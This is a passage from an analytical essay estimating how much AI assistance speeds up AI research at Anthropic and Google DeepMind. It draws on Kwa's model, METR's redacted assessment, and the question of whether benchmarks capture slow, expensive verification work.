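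The second objection is that people now write code that is barely useful, such as code to diagram how a project's tasks depend on one another. The model accounts for falling value, since each extra line is worth less when σ is low. It may not account for enough of it, especially if people write code for fun or because company policy encourages it. Suppose AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains after removing the excess is nearly worthless. The useful increase in code is then 2.7x, and total output rises by only 1.6x.

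Other errors would make the simple estimate too low. For example, if AI made everything except coding 1.3 times faster, the estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. Kwa's overall guess is about 2.5x, and probably more than 2x.

AI progress depends on computing as well as researchers, so researchers who get 2.5 times as much done speed it up by less than 2.5 times. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is the researchers' speedup to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing to the power 0.45. If computing stays the same, a 2.83x speedup for researchers makes research 1.77x as fast, a 2.5x speedup makes it about 1.65x as fast, and doubling the pace takes a speedup of about 3.5x. This explains how Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short of" a doubling while its engineers were merging several times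 as much code.

The formula is probably optimistic about work that is expensive to check. It assumes extra thinking can make up for missing experiments with an elasticity of substitution of 1, but one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates for large experiments was close to zero.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x.

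According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. That is about 1,100 hours, which would cost $110,000 at $100 an hour. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR says this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are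 less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The result also depends on including unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress, but that adding the internal models rules out that reading. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR relied on Anthropic's records for the internal scores and did not try the unreleased models itself.

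METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old pace without the additional help from AI, so the speedup from AI would be 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7x. This is close to the 1.77x from Kwa's simple version, but the agreement is partly luck, because Kwa compares researchers with and without AI, while METR's starting period already included some help from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025.

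Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information was confidential and could speed up other developers. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks. METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it.

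*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot examine the reasons for that conclusion, however much time or money they spend. The details of bottlenecks would have been especially useful, because they might have shown whether code review or large experiments were holding up the work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

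Public and private statements differed too. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the gain in research speed from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

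### Google DeepMind's figures

In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no comparable change. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company found no significant speedup in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing and organizational investment.

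Google DeepMind also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is compatible with Anthropic's 80%, because AI can write every line of a change that a human steered, as when an engineer asks for a change, corrects the first attempt and merges the second. How much the 88% limits the speedup depends on how long the steering takes. If the other 12% of changes took no human time and the 88% took as long as before, engineers would be 1.14 times as fast. If the 88% took a quarter as long as before, they would be about 4.5 times as fast.

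A few weeks later, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, sounded more impressed. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The situation may have changed between the two statements, but both could also be true of the same period. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help could be the only reason an index keeps rising at a steady rate.

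The gap between the two companies may not reflect a real difference, because each company uses its own index and METR's estimates for Anthropic went as low as 1.1x, which is close to no speedup. The difference could still be real, since the companies use different models and may have given them different work.

### Whether benchmarks reflect work that is expensive to check

Code counts barely reflect time-consuming checks. A merged line adds the same amount to the total whether two colleagues spent an hour reviewing it or nobody read it, and skipping reviews would raise the count. A three-week comparison of two optimizers may add only a few lines.

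A capability index is harder to interpret, partly because it mostly leaves out tasks that take a lot of work to check. A company needs a score for every model on every benchmark, which is only practical if each score takes little work. The index can therefore rise quickly while models remain poor at judging whether a paper is new. In Epoch AI's test, described by Owen and Bye, agents reached at most 15% of the gain from a published method, which no benchmark of short questions would have shown.

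The second is how quickly the company produces better models, which is the result of all its research, including large training runs and the tuning of rival methods. If expensive comparisons had delayed all of that work, Anthropic's index would probably not have started rising twice as fast. So METR's estimate is some evidence that slow checks have not yet stopped overall progress from speeding up, even though the benchmarks are easy to score.

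A speedup in the index is not strong evidence that the slow checks got faster. A company can also raise its index by moving effort to the kind of training that improves benchmark scores most, such as reinforcement learning on tasks with answer keys. The index would then speed up while research on open questions went no faster. Telling these explanations apart requires separate figures for each stage of model training, and METR's public version has none, according to Bot Mutiny. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

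The index will probably become less useful as models improve, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The best models already score close to the maximum, which leaves little room to show further gains. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Other sciences have a similar gap between desk work and slow experiments. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but it helps them less in the laboratory.

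Data on how researchers spend their time would help more than another index. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers this, along with lines of code, the number of experiments and the company's own version of the capability index. Suppose researchers spent 20% of their time checking results before AI and now spend 60%. If each check takes as long as it used to, they are checking three times as many results, regardless of how the amount of code has changed. If the share stayed at 20% while output grew eightfold, then either AI has taken over most of the checking or people are checking much less carefully. Finding out which would require rechecking a sample of the results.
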